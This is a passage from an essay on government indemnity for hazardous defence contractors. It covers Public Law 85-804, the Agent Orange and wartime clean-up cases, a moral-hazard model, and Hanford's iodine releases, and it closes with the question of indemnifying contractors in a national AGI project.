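3. If the officer supports it, the file goes up to the head of the agency with a definition of the risk that both sides accept. It must also state that indemnity would help national defence, that liability could exceed the financial protection reasonably available, and that the company is complying with the government's safety requirements.
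4. The head of the agency decides and signs a memorandum. For an Army contract this is the Secretary of the Army.
5. The contracting officer adds the standard clause and the agreed definition to the contract. A subcontractor gets protection only if officials approve it in writing.
6. If someone later makes a claim, the company has to tell the government promptly and follow its directions on whether to fight or settle. The government pays once the head of the agency finds the amount just and reasonable, and it can pay the injured directly.

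Suppose a company destroys old nerve-gas shells for the Army and has an insurance policy that pays up to $200 million after the company pays the first $5 million. A fire releases gas, and the neighbours win $900 million. The company pays its $5 million, the insurer pays $200 million, and the government covers the remaining $695 million if the fire falls within the contract's definition of the risk. If the company had defined the risk as an explosion, the government might not have to cover the fire.

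Indemnity can also cover late claims. The Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals (2011) quotes an older defence contract that covered a claim if its cause arose while the company was doing the work, even if the claim came later. The current clause also remains in force after the contract ends.

A contractor that does not go through this procedure may still have a standard clause on liability to third persons, but the clause gives weaker protection. GAO objected to the old version because it exposed the government to unlimited liability, and wanted the promise restricted to available appropriations. Critics, whose arguments GAO later reported, replied that a promise restricted in this way would be a "naked promise", since the money might have run out by the time a loss occurred. They also argued that the Comptroller General had approved such a clause in 1943, though the war powers were in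 force then.

### What happened to a company without a promise

Hercules was part of DuPont until a 1912 antitrust decree split up DuPont's explosives business. In the 1960s, Hercules made Agent Orange, a weedkiller that American forces sprayed in Vietnam. The government specified the formula and how the manufacturers should mark the drums. It placed the orders under the Defense Production Act, so the companies could not lawfully refuse them. None of the contracts promised indemnity.

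Veterans who blamed the chemical for their illnesses sued the manufacturers. In 1984, just before the trial, the companies settled for $180 million. Hercules paid nearly $19 million of that, and the Wm. T. Thompson Company paid about $3 million. Both then asked the government to repay them.

The companies had a sympathetic case because they had made what the government ordered, by its formula and under compulsion, and they claimed that it had known more than they did about the danger. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), they argued that the government had promised by its conduct, though not in writing, that its specifications were sound and that it would cover the companies if following those specifications led to lawsuits.

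The Supreme Court rejected both arguments by six votes to two. The government implicitly promises that a contractor who follows its specifications can produce a satisfactory product, but the Court thought this promise covered problems in making the product, not claims by people harmed by it years later. The Court also declined to infer an indemnity, because doing so would mean believing that a contracting officer had agreed to an unlimited commitment that the Antideficiency Act forbade him to make. Congress had also created detailed procedures for granting indemnities, including the one in Public Law 85-804, which would have been pointless if courts could infer an indemnity from the circumstances.

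Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, dissented. He thought the companies should be allowed to try to prove at trial that both sides had understood the government to be taking the risk. Such an understanding does not seem far-fetched, given how much pressure the government had put on the companies. Even if his view had prevailed, they would have faced years of litigation over what officials had meant in the 1960s.

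If DuPont had started work relying only on Groves's appeals and a reactor had later burned, the company would have made much the same argument as Hercules. In light of that later case, DuPont seems to have been wise to insist on a written indemnity, even in the short letter contract.

### The 1943 clause and its successors

The table compares DuPont's Article XXXII with the two standard clauses that a hazardous contractor is most likely to have now.

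| | DuPont, 1943 | Price-Anderson clause for Energy Department contractors | Public Law 85-804 clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the government's promise | None | More than $13 billion for an accident in the United States | No dollar limit, but only for risks the contract defines |
| Private insurance | A policy backed by a government deposit | Normally none | Insurance pays first; the company bears the deductible |
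| Exception for misconduct | Bad faith or wilful misconduct by a listed corporate officer | None for claims by the public | Wilful misconduct or lack of good faith by a principal official, but the public's claims stay covered |
| Approval | Secretary of War and the President | Required by law where the risk exists | Head of the agency, contract by contract |
| Reporting | Contract secret | Public survey of causes after a serious accident, except for classified findings | Yearly reports to Congress under the 1958 law, later discontinued |
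| Injured outsiders | Could sue for their full loss | Share a limited fund; Congress has undertaken to consider further help | Can sue for their full loss; the government may pay them directly |

The exceptions differ more than their wording suggests. Under Article XXXII, DuPont could have lost its indemnity if an officer acted dishonestly, and injured neighbours could then have collected only from the company. Neither modern clause leaves neighbours in that position. Under the Public Law 85-804 clause, the company loses cover for damage to its own property and for the government's claims against it, but the government still pays for the neighbours' injuries.

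This clause's "principal officials" also include a manager in charge of a whole plant, whom DuPont's list left out. If he knowingly kept a leaking plant running, the company could lose the value of its equipment. At an Energy Department site, the company would keep its indemnity whatever the manager had done, but it could be fined and he could be prosecuted.

These terms have protected workers less well than neighbours. Price-Anderson excludes workers' compensation claims by employees at the site of a nuclear accident, so a technician with radiation sickness generally has to rely on the compensation system. The Public Law 85-804 clause does cover claims by the contractor's employees, but it repays only what the company owes them. Where a state's compensation law bars an employee from suing, the company may owe nothing more for the government to repay.

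## Did the government pay when claims came decades later?

The government had to pay in the main court cases over wartime promises, but only after the companies had spent years in litigation. By then some of the contracts were more than sixty years old and important papers had disappeared. The claims were for the cost of cleaning up contaminated land, a kind of liability that did not exist in the 1940s.

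### Nine metal shops

In the 1980s the Department of Energy was tracing contaminated sites from the early atomic programme. Some were private metal shops that had worked on uranium for DuPont or the University of Chicago. The department did not own them, so it had to establish that it had legal authority to clean them up. In September 1985 Aerospace Corporation advised the department that it had this authority for nine shops and any similar ones found later.

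Many of the shops had changed hands. C. H. Schnorr & Company, in Springdale, Pennsylvania, had machined about half of a rush order for 48,000 uranium slugs in 1944. In 1980 the building belonged to a clothing manufacturer, which had bought it in 1967 from a maker of coat hangers and apparently knew nothing about the uranium. A survey in October 1980 found contamination in one small area. Baker Brothers of Toledo had gone out of business, and its machinery had been auctioned. Surveyors checked three buildings there in 1981 and found radioactive anomalies in two, but no immediate hazard.

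DuPont had bought most of this work through purchase orders, but the surviving microfilm file of them contained only one order relevant to the nine shops. There was no record of who was supposed to clean up afterwards. At B&T Metals in Ohio, the last step in 1943 seems to have been a visual check that the sweepings and scrap were gone, which could easily have missed contamination that only an instrument would detect.

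Aerospace Corporation based its advice mainly on two points: the shops had known little about the dangers of uranium and had relied on the Met Lab and DuPont for safety, and the government had indemnified both contractors. Aerospace also noted that secrecy had kept the shops from learning more.

The indemnities are the weaker of the two points. They probably did not cover the shops, and they certainly did not cover a clothing manufacturer that bought the building twenty years later. They do show that the government had accepted the risks of the uranium work. That might be enough for an agency deciding whether it may spend money on a site, but a company suing for repayment would need a promise that covered that company. Aerospace Corporation was also only making a recommendation, which the department still had to approve.

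### The clean-up law of 1980

Congress passed the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA) in 1980. The law makes the parties responsible for a contaminated site pay to clean it up, including companies that operated there or arranged for waste disposal. A company can be liable for waste it dumped decades before the law existed, even if dumping was legal at the time.

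A company facing such a bill could argue that the government was also a responsible party, because officials had controlled the wartime work. In *FMC Corp. v. United States* (1994), a federal appeals court accepted a broad version of this argument. Courts later became less receptive, and *WWII Era Government Contractor Indemnification Clauses Come to the Fore* (2016) describes how contractors turned instead to the promises in their old contracts.

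Under CERCLA, a company cannot use an indemnity to escape its liability to the authorities, but it can still enforce another party's promise to reimburse it.

### DuPont at Morgantown

In November 1940 DuPont agreed to build and run a government-owned plant at Morgantown, West Virginia, which made ammonia for munitions. The government agreed to pay DuPont its costs plus a fixed fee, and to hold it harmless against any loss, expense or damage "of any kind whatsoever" connected with the work.

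Two years before DuPont asked for one dollar at Hanford, this contract gave it both a fixed fee and an indemnity with no stated limit. Route Fifty's *Federal Contract Law* (2003), a column on the case, says that such a broad promise was apparently not unusual at the time. The judgment does not give the size of the fee, but nothing in it suggests that the fee was nominal. The contract therefore makes it even less likely that DuPont took the one-dollar fee at Hanford in exchange for indemnity.

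The exception was much wider at Morgantown, however. DuPont lost its protection there if its corporate officers, or the people in charge of the whole plant, failed to act in good faith or to take their normal degree of care. It could therefore have lost its indemnity because a plant manager was careless. DuPont had obtained better terms for Hanford, the more dangerous job, where it could lose its indemnity only through bad faith or wilful misconduct by a listed officer.

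In 1984 the Environmental Protection Agency told DuPont that it proposed to add Morgantown to its list of priority sites. Six years later DuPont and several other companies agreed to investigate the contamination and study what to do about it. DuPont spent $1,322,334.83 on lawyers and consultants. In 1993 it asked the Army Corps of Engineers to repay the money, but received no answer. Negotiations failed and DuPont sued. In 2002 Judge Turner, of the Court of Federal Claims, ruled for the government.

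DuPont appealed to the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for this kind of claim. The government argued that the indemnity should not cover CERCLA costs because nobody in 1940 could have had that law in mind. In *E.I. Du Pont De Nemours and Company, Inc. v. United States* (2004), Judge Michel wrote for the court that a promise to cover expenses of any kind whatsoever included unforeseeable ones.

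He added that the clean-up law had grown out of the much older law of nuisance. The government conceded at the hearing that the indemnity would have covered neighbouring landowners' claims if the plant had polluted the groundwater in the 1940s and they had sued DuPont for harm to themselves and their livestock.

Nobody accused DuPont of bad faith or carelessness, so the court did not have to decide how the exception worked.

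### How a doubtful promise became enforceable

Turner had agreed with DuPont's reading of the wording. He thought it quite reasonable to assume that both sides had meant the government to bear practically all the risk. But he held that the Antideficiency Act made such an open-ended promise void.

The First War Powers Act supported the Hanford indemnity but not the one at Morgantown, because Congress passed it a year after DuPont signed the Morgantown contract. Turner also relied on the spending limit in Roosevelt's executive order of December 1941.

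DuPont did not challenge this part of his reasoning on appeal. It relied instead on the Contract Settlement Act of 1944, which Congress had passed so that agencies could wind up war contracts quickly and fairly and let factories return to civilian production. As Michel explained it, the Act saved the indemnity in several steps:

1. In 1940 the Army promised to indemnify DuPont, possibly without any legal authority to do so.
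2. In 1944 Congress allowed agencies settling war contracts to indemnify contractors, whatever other laws said. It also told them to correct technical defects in old commitments, and not to take advantage of them.
3. In 1946 the Army and DuPont ended the Morgantown contract. Their agreement released most claims but kept the indemnity alive.
4. By keeping it, the Army confirmed the promise it had made in 1940, and this time it had the authority.

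The government replied that the 1944 Act covered only claims closely tied to ending a contract, such as those of employees or suppliers. Michel pointed out that Congress had written "any claims by any person". The government also argued that the Act limited payments to funds for the Second World War. Michel saw no such limit, and the government had not claimed that the Defense Department lacked funds for war procurement when DuPont applied in 1993.

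Neither side could find the 1946 agreement on which the claim depended. DuPont reconstructed it from the form its own lawyers had approved, from the War Department's standard form, and from signed agreements for other munitions plants, including some run by other companies. The trial court accepted that the missing agreement had contained the same terms, and the government did not dispute this on appeal.

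The standard form helped in another way. When the War Department published it in November 1944, the department told officials to preserve any indemnities in the contracts they were ending, so it evidently believed that the new Act allowed this.

The Federal Circuit reversed the judgment and sent the case back to the trial court to determine what the government owed DuPont. The decision did not concern the Hanford contract, but that contract's indemnity would have been easier to defend because the President had approved it. DuPont would still have had to deal with whatever it signed when the Hanford contract ended.

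### Ford and claims "not now known"

Ford built B-24 bombers for the government at Willow Run, near Ypsilanti, Michigan, under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract from 1941. The factory's metal treatment produced acid and cyanide waste, some of which ended up in a lagoon and the land around it. In 1988 state and federal officials told Ford and six other parties that they would have to help pay for the clean-up. An arbitration later set Ford's share at 9.763 per cent. Ford said it had spent almost $7.2 million defending and settling the claim.

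Ford's contract listed the costs the government would repay, including claims by others for deaths, injuries and property damage arising from the work, but it had no sweeping promise like DuPont's. The agreement that ended the contract in 1946 had survived, and it let Ford recover the cost of third-party claims that were "not now known" to its management.

The trial court thought the agreement covered only claims that already existed in 1946 or arose soon afterwards. In *Ford Motor Company v. United States*, Judge Newman (2004) disagreed. The agreement set no time limit, and contamination was damage to property, so Ford could recover its costs even though the clean-up law came more than thirty years later.

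Earlier cases supported this view. In 1957 a court let Houdaille Industries recover extra unemployment insurance contributions it owed because of a wartime contract, even though the contract had ended in 1946. The following year United States Rubber recovered costs under a clause much like Ford's. But those companies had waited only about a decade, compared with half a century for Ford.

Judge Alvin Schall, who had sat on the panel in the DuPont case, dissented. He accepted that a promise to cover every kind of loss could include costs imposed by an unforeseen law. But Ford's contract listed fourteen kinds of cost, and he thought the parties meant the government to take on only those risks. Paying to clean up land under a new statute was not obviously the same as paying for damaged property. His reading is reasonable, and it shows how much safer DuPont's wording was for the contractor.

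Ford also nearly lost over a deadline. The Contract Settlement Act gave a company ninety days to sue after an agency delivered its written findings on a claim. The Air Force had rejected Ford's request in August 1995, and Ford did not sue until 1998. The suit was still timely because Ford had not formally asked for findings until March 1998, and the Air Force never produced any.

### Aviation fuel and the word "charges"

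Shell and three other oil companies had a different kind of contract. In 1942 and 1943 they agreed to sell aviation fuel from their own refineries in Southern California to a government corporation, at a price meant to give them a profit of 6 to 7 per cent. They received no general indemnity, but in a clause headed "Taxes" the government promised to pay "any new or additional taxes, fees, or charges" that the law might impose on them because of the fuel.

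Making the fuel used large amounts of sulphuric acid. The government twice refused applications to build plants to reprocess the used acid, and it would not prioritize the rail cars needed to take the waste elsewhere. The companies dumped much of it in Fullerton, where the man who ran the site had a city permit. In 1991 the United States and California sued the companies for the cleanup costs.

At first a court in California put the whole cost on the federal government. An appeals court reversed most of that ruling in 2002 because the government had never owned or controlled most of the waste. The government remained responsible only for waste from a chemical it had owned, about 5.5 per cent of the total. The companies then tried to recover the rest through their contracts.

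The government argued that a clause about taxes could not cover environmental damage. It pointed to other wartime contracts, including DuPont's at Morgantown, that had both a tax clause and a separate promise to hold the contractor harmless. If the tax clause covered this sort of liability, officials would hardly have needed the second promise.

This was a good argument, but it failed. Judge Wallach (2014), in *Shell Oil Company v. US*, held that "charges" meant costs, and that CERCLA, a federal law, had imposed new costs on the companies. He noted that DuPont's tax clause did not mention "new or additional" charges, and that a promise to cover losses protected a company against different things than a promise to cover charges imposed by law. He also saw the companies' modest profit as part of a bargain in which the government took on risks the companies could not control. Judge Jimmie Reyna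 dissented, arguing that the clause covered only taxes and similar items.

The agreements ending the fuel contracts were missing too, and this time their absence hurt the government. Both sides accepted that the agreements had settled "all other issues" in the late 1940s. But the government had to prove that the companies had given up future claims, and it couldn't without the documents.

On the Antideficiency Act, Wallach interpreted the war powers more broadly than Turner had. Roosevelt had given the War Production Board broad authority over procurement in January 1942, and the board's chairman had passed some of it to the corporation that bought the fuel. The documents granting this authority did not mention unlimited promises, but Wallach held that together they gave the corporation the President's power to make them.

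The trial court then found, in January 2017, that all of the waste came from the fuel contracts, as Mealey's (2017) reported. The companies won $99,509,847.32, including interest, and the Federal Circuit upheld the award in July 2018, according to Justia's *Shell Oil Co. v. United States* (2018). That was 27 years after the government sued them. The companies had also won in 2010, but that victory was thrown out because the trial judge's wife owned shares in the parent of two of the companies.

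The table lists what each contractor relied on, according to Michel, Newman and Wallach. The amount for the oil companies comes from Justia.

| | DuPont, Morgantown | Ford, Willow Run | Four oil companies, California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Costs plus a fixed fee | Costs plus a fixed fee | A price with 6 to 7 per cent profit expected |
| Wording that carried the case | Loss or expense "of any kind whatsoever" | Claims for damage to property, including those "not now known" | "Any new or additional taxes, fees, or charges" |
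| Agreement ending the contract | Missing, but reconstructed; indemnity kept | Survived; unknown claims kept | Missing; government could not prove a release |
| Answer to the Antideficiency Act | Contract Settlement Act | Contract Settlement Act, following DuPont's case | First War Powers Act |
| Amount | $1.3 million in costs claimed | Almost $7.2 million in costs claimed | $99.5 million awarded, with interest |

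These promises were eventually worth a great deal to a large company, but a small one might not have survived the wait for payment. DuPont's Hanford contract protected against this better because it promised direct payment, though DuPont might still have had to sue if officials had refused.

### What the cases left open

Companies brought all three cases, not sick workers or neighbours. Public authorities had made the companies pay for contaminated land, and the courts decided whether the companies could pass the cost back to the federal government. In the fuel case, the government had sued the companies for clean-up costs and then had to repay them.

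A person who fell ill would have had to win his own suit against the contractor before an indemnity could help him. The indemnity would then have made it more likely that the contractor could pay.

Injured people can also receive compensation when the company has no indemnity. Asbestos manufacturers paid damages to wartime shipyard workers with asbestos diseases, then asked the government to reimburse them. A court rejected their claim in 1987 because it relied on an implied promise, which the court thought the Antideficiency Act ruled out.

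The question these judgments left open arose on the largest scale when people who lived near Hanford sued its former operators, including DuPont, over illnesses they blamed on radioactive releases from the plant.

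## Did indemnity and a nominal fee make operators less careful?

The neighbours who sued over Hanford blamed radioactive iodine, most of which escaped while DuPont ran the plant. DuPont had known since 1942 that the government would pay for almost any harm the company caused. The obvious worry is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the harm.

An indemnity could make an operator less careful because a company that won't have to pay for an accident has less reason to spend money on preventing one. DuPont's indemnity was especially strong, since it applied except in cases of bad faith or wilful misconduct by a senior officer. But the government also repaid DuPont's costs, so the company had less financial reason to skimp on precautions.

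### A model with invented numbers

Suppose an operator is deciding how much to spend on care. Its expected cost is:

(1 − r)x + p(x)[(1 − i) · min(H, A) + R]

Here x is the operator's spending on care, and r is the share of it that the client repays. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. H is the harm an accident would do, and A is the value of what the operator owns. The operator's liability is the smaller of H and A, because it cannot pay out more than it owns. The client indemnifies a share i of that liability. R is the operator's loss of reputation, which nobody can repay.

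Suppose that spending $5 million on precautions would cut the chance of an accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. An accident would cause $1 billion of harm and cost the operator $50 million through damage to its reputation. The operator has assets of $400 million.

| Terms | Expected cost without the precaution | Expected cost with it | Operator's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repayment, no indemnity | $9 million | $9.5 million | Declines |
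| Indemnity only | $1 million | $5.5 million | Declines |
| Repayment only | $9 million | $4.5 million | Accepts |
| Both in full | $1 million | $0.5 million | Accepts |

With neither indemnity nor a nominal fee, an accident would cost the operator $450 million. A precaution that lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point is therefore worth $4.5 million to the operator, so it won't spend the $5 million the precaution costs. The precaution would reduce expected harm to society by $10 million, twice its cost. The operator ignores much of that benefit because it would go bankrupt long before it had paid for all the damage.

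When both terms apply in full, the operator risks only its reputation. The operator values the precaution at just $0.5 million but takes it because it costs the operator nothing.

The indemnity still does harm, because it leaves the operator with only a ninth of its earlier incentive to be careful. To persuade the operator to take the precaution, the client would have to repay more than 90 per cent of its cost under a full indemnity, compared with a little over 10 per cent without one.

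The result in the first row also depends on the operator's wealth. An operator with more than $450 million would pay for the precaution itself, but would not buy it if given an indemnity without repayment.

### What the model leaves out

Some kinds of care have costs that the operator cannot bill to the client. A senior manager has to read the inspection reports, argue with the engineers and sometimes stop the work. The client may repay his salary, but the company loses his attention to its other business. If that loss comes to $1 million, an operator without indemnity will still take the precaution, because it is worth $4.5 million to the company. With full indemnity the precaution is worth only $0.5 million, so the operator will not take it. This is the most plausible way for moral hazard to survive in a contract that repays every billed cost.

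The model also leaves out the client, the government. Under full repayment and full indemnity, the government pays $5 million for the precaution and avoids $10 million of expected harm, so it should order the work even if the operator is indifferent. In effect, the two terms together leave the decision to the government. That is fine if officials understand the danger and have time to deal with it. But if the precaution delays the first bomb by a week, and they think a week is worth $50 million, they will refuse it.

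The Army was this kind of client, since it both paid for care and set the deadline. *The Early Hanford Reactor Site* (Gnatowski, 2019), an undergraduate thesis based largely on published histories, reports, for example, that late in 1943 Colonel Franklin Matthias, the Army's officer at Hanford, ordered DuPont to install water treatment safeguards on the second reactor but not the first, so that the first could start making plutonium.

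Schedule pressure affected ordinary work too. According to the Manhattan District, construction sometimes went so fast that men worked one above another on four levels at once. At the experimental reactor in Oak Ridge, DuPont put up steel at night, which was very unusual and needed special lighting.

Safety precautions could also speed up the work. When another contractor, J. A. Jones, gave safety belts and lines to a crew cleaning overhead beams, the men worked so much faster that the company could do the job with half as many.

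Secrecy is a more serious omission, because a company loses its reputation only if people find out. If R is zero in the model, a fully indemnified operator gains nothing from the precaution. Secrecy also led the Army to turn away the insurers and most state labour inspectors, and the District admitted that this removed some of the normal pressure to prevent accidents. It tried to make up for this with its own inspections, and its safety staff peaked at 72 in June 1944.

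### Injuries at work

The District counted injuries the same way across its contractors. Its frequency rate was the number of disabling injuries per million hours worked. An injury counted as disabling if it killed or permanently disabled someone, or kept them from returning to work the next day.

| Operating contractor | 1944 | First half of 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| DuPont, Hanford | 1.31 | 1.16 |
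| Clinton Laboratories, home of the X-10 reactor | 2.66 | 1.67 |
| Carbide, K-25 | 8.09 | 8.40 |
| Tennessee Eastman, Y-12 | 7.08 | 7.29 |
| All District operations | 8.09 | 6.78 |

DuPont's rates correspond to seven injuries in 1944 and eight in the first half of 1945. At the District's average rates, there would have been about 90. The difference is much too large to be chance, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that DuPont had stopped caring about safety.

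Low injury rates are also hard to credit to the contract. The University of Chicago had an indemnity and probably no fee, and it ran Clinton Laboratories with a low injury rate. But the injury rate for operations in the District's Chicago area, where the university was the main contractor, was 10.27 in the first half of 1945, well above average.

DuPont's own record supports the same conclusion. While building Hanford, it had a rate of about 6.4 to the end of 1944, only slightly better than the 7.1 for all the District's construction. The fee and the indemnity were the same for building the plant as for running it, so if they had made DuPont so careful, they should have had the same effect during construction. Construction was a harder test, though, because the workforce kept changing. The Manhattan District's history of the construction reports that recruiters hired 94,307 people for the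 job.

DuPont's habits are a better explanation. The company had made explosives since it began in 1802, according to the Department of Energy, and the District encouraged contractors to adopt their parent companies' safety rules. The kind of work probably helped too, because workers who handled uranium by remote control from behind seven feet of concrete had fewer chances to injure their hands.

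Operators also did not need a nominal fee to keep injuries low. In the first half of 1945, the plants of the Army's Ordnance Department, which normally paid its contractors a fee, had an injury rate of 4.30, lower than the District's 6.78. *AEC's Safety Record* (Physics Today, 1952) put the rate for the Atomic Energy Commission's operating contractors at 2.65 in 1951, against 5.82 for the chemical industry in 1950. It singled out General Electric at Hanford, five years after DuPont had left.

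The injury rates are an imperfect measure of safety because they partly reflect leave policy. The District attributed part of a very high rate in Iowa, 61.76 to the end of 1944, to a contractor's generous leave policy, which turned minor injuries into lost-time injuries. A contractor with a strict policy would look safer than it was. There is no sign that DuPont lowered its rate this way, but the statistics cannot rule it out.

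More importantly, the rates leave out the harm that DuPont's indemnity was meant to cover. They count falls and burns, but not cancers that workers developed twenty years later or any harm to people outside the site.

### Five hundred extra tubes

In September 1943 the plan was for each Hanford reactor to have about 1,500 tubes of uranium. The parties already feared that radioactive by-products would build up in the uranium and absorb the neutrons that kept the reaction going. In the *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford* they wrote that the by-products might "poison" a reactor so quickly that it never made a useful amount of plutonium. They also thought that losing as few as 15 of the most important tubes might stop a reactor.

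Their stated remedy was to minimise neutron-absorbing water and aluminium. DuPont's engineers also left room for more uranium. The finished reactors had 2,004 tubes (Heeb, 1993, *Iodine-131 Releases from the Hanford Site, 1944 Through 1947*), about 500 more than planned.

The B Reactor started up in September 1944. Soon after it reached high power, its output began to fall, and then it stopped. Some hours later it restarted, then lost power again. The cause was xenon-135, a by-product that absorbs neutrons extremely well and decays within a day or two. Once the operators loaded uranium into the spare tubes, the reaction had enough neutrons to run at full power despite the xenon. Without those tubes, DuPont would have faced a long delay or much lower output.

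Adding the extra tubes was good engineering, and the contract made it easy because the government paid for them. A company working for a fixed price would have paid for the tubes itself and might well have left them out. But the government would also have paid for them if DuPont had earned an ordinary fixed fee, so this example supports reimbursing costs rather than the one-dollar fee.

The tubes are also weak evidence about moral hazard because they protected production, which the Army wanted as much as DuPont did. A precaution that protected the neighbours but slowed the plant down was the harder test.

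### Iodine from the stacks

One such precaution at Hanford was to let the uranium cool before processing it. To extract the plutonium, workers dissolved the uranium in acid, and radioactive gases escaped up the stack. The parties had expected this in 1943, but the main gas they knew of was xenon. They calculated that a cubic foot of it would be safe to breathe only after mixing with a cube of air two miles on each side.

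Iodine-131 turned out to matter most. It settled on the ground, entered the food chain and collected in people's thyroid glands. It loses half its radioactivity every eight days. The 1943 plan was to store the uranium under water for two months, partly to let its radioactivity fall, which would have left only about 1/180 of the iodine-131. After sixteen days, a quarter would remain, or 45 times as much.

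The plant did not keep to the plan. *Objectives and Goals of HEDR*, a National Academies review of the official dose study, says that in the first few years the plant processed fuel after only a few days of cooling because plutonium was urgently needed. It gives the short cooling as the main reason why most of the iodine escaped between 1944 and 1947.

The official study, the Hanford Environmental Dose Reconstruction, began in 1987 under the Department of Energy and later passed to the federal health department. For it, Heeb reconstructed the plant's daily operations from its own records. He estimated that it released 685,000 curies of iodine-131 from 1944 to 1947, with a range of about 616,000 to 775,000. (A curie is a unit of radioactivity.) The yearly figures were:

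- **1944:** 2,139 curies, all in December.
- **1945:** 555,089 curies.
- **1946:** 96,284 curies.
- **1947:** 31,848 curies.

General Electric took over in September 1946, so more than nine-tenths of the total escaped while DuPont was the operator. For comparison, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island released 15 curies of iodine-131, according to CD Summary, an Oregon public health newsletter.

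These figures are estimates and have been revised before. An earlier round of the same study gave 406,000 curies, and the figure rose after researchers found old plant records in storage. The National Research Council's *Overall Impressions* criticized how much of the wider dose study reviewers had to take on trust. Still, none of these doubts suggests that the releases were small.

It is less clear who was responsible. Gnatowski writes that the plant's operators were trying to meet the delivery schedule for Los Alamos. They processed fuel too early and released gas when the winds were poor, although scientists had expected them to time the releases to suit the weather. But the Army, not DuPont, set the delivery schedule and could have accepted later deliveries.

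DuPont did not ignore the danger either. In spring 1945 it began measuring radioactive deposits near the stacks and checking workers' thyroids. Gnatowski says that the Army dismissed the company's questions about health studies, and that DuPont eventually started its own research on the Columbia River. By December 1945 vegetation was contaminated as far away as Walla Walla, one of the towns the insurance negotiators had worried about in 1943.

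The timing weakens the wartime excuse. Releases were highest in September and October 1945, after Japan had surrendered, at roughly 90,000 curies each month. Processing more fuel may account for part of that. DuPont lengthened the cooling time after the war, and monthly releases fell to about 8,600 curies by August 1946, its last month as operator. Under General Electric, they fell to about 260 curies in December 1947.

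General Electric had the same liability insurance as DuPont, so protection from claims cannot by itself explain why releases were so high in 1945 or fell so far afterwards. The urgency of the work is a better explanation for both.

The indemnity may still have made it easier for DuPont to accept the Army's hurry, though there is no document in which anyone at the company reasons this way. If DuPont had expected to pay the neighbours itself, it might have refused to process such fresh fuel, and the Army would have had trouble replacing the company. The indemnity removed the financial risk, and secrecy protected DuPont's reputation for at least several decades.

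### The effect of a fee of one dollar

The argument for a nominal fee is that an operator with no profit to protect has no reason to skimp on safety. Under a fixed-price contract, every dollar spent on safety reduces the company's profit, a conflict DuPont did not face because its fee was nominal.

An ordinary fee was fixed just as the dollar was, so the choice between them can only have made a small difference to how careful a company was. A company with a good fee might hurry to finish so that its managers could start earning the next one, or keep quiet about a problem for fear of losing a profitable client. DuPont wanted to leave atomic work after the war and would have lost no income by annoying the Army. This put it in an unusually good position to refuse an unsafe order, though the iodine releases suggest that it made little use of that freedom.

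The argument against a nominal fee is that it leaves the client with nothing to withhold. For this reason, the Atomic Energy Commission's negotiator wanted to pay AT&T a fee at Sandia in 1949.

In the model, a client could make the operator more careful by threatening to withhold part of its fee, but not if the fee is only a dollar. The fully indemnified operator skips the precaution because it would take $1 million of management attention, while skipping it costs an average of $0.5 million through damage to its reputation. If the client had a 50 per cent chance of catching the omission and would then withhold $2 million of the fee, skipping the precaution would cost the operator another $1 million on average. The total of $1.5 million would be enough to make the operator take the precaution.

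Withholding a fee only after an accident would work less well. If the operator stood to lose a $20 million fee, a one-percentage-point drop in the chance of an accident would save it $200,000 on average. Withholding a fee works better for punishing bad practice that an inspector can see.

It can also backfire. An operator that loses money whenever an inspector finds a fault has a reason to hide faults from inspectors.

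In any case, the Army did not use its leverage over contractors even when it had some. The Manhattan District wrote that it had never needed to use its contractual powers to enforce safety, or even threaten to use them. This included its dealings with Carbide and Tennessee Eastman, which both worked for fixed fees. The District presented this as proof of good cooperation, and it may have been. But one would also expect a client that badly needed the product to avoid conflict with the companies making it.

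A substantial fee gives the client power over the operator, but this benefits people living nearby only if the client cares more about safety than about the deadline. The objection to the one-dollar fee is therefore stronger in peacetime than it was in 1943.

A company that earns nothing from a job may also send its second-best people to do it. That did not happen at Hanford, where DuPont's team included its future president, Crawford Greenewalt.

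### Too few cases

The lack of an explosion at Hanford's reactors is very weak evidence that DuPont was careful. With the model's invented numbers, taking the precaution raises an operator's chance of avoiding an accident from 98 to 99 per cent. Distinguishing operators that take the precaution from those that skip it by counting accidents would require hundreds of similar contracts.

The Manhattan Project had only a handful of operators, and they ran different kinds of plant. All of them worked in secret and to a wartime deadline, so there is no operator free of those pressures to compare them with. General Electric later ran the same reactors as DuPont, but by then the war had ended and the staff had learned a great deal about radioactive iodine.

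DuPont also chose its own terms. A company that turned down a large fee to protect its name would probably have worked carefully whatever it was paid. Its low injury rate and its one-dollar fee may therefore both have come from concern for its reputation, without either causing the other.

The closest to a fair comparison with Hanford is DuPont's ammonia plant at Morgantown, where the company earned a fee and could lose its indemnity if the plant manager was careless. If DuPont had been clearly more careful at Morgantown than at Hanford, that would be some evidence of moral hazard. But an ammonia plant releases no iodine, so the comparison could not cover precautions against iodine releases, which mattered most at Hanford.

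## Should a national AGI project offer its contractors these terms?

Since 2024 an official commission and several writers have proposed that the US government pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) through something like the Manhattan Project. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. If the government hired private companies to build it, it would have to decide, as Groves did, what to pay and promise them.

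There is a reasonable case for indemnifying today's AI developers against very large losses, but a weak one for copying DuPont's whole contract, because these companies have little in common with DuPont in 1942.

### What the proposals leave out

The best-known official proposal for a national AGI project is the first key recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, a report that all twelve commissioners voted to approve. The commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It wanted Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the money to pay for them. It also wanted AI equipment to have a "DX" rating, which gives an order top priority for defence supplies.

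The recommendation does not mention liability, fees or who would own the finished system. Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters that the commission stressed public-private partnerships but gave no specific investment strategies. Multiyear authority would not settle the question of indemnity either, because it lets an agency commit to several years of purchases, not to the unknown sum that an open-ended indemnity could require.

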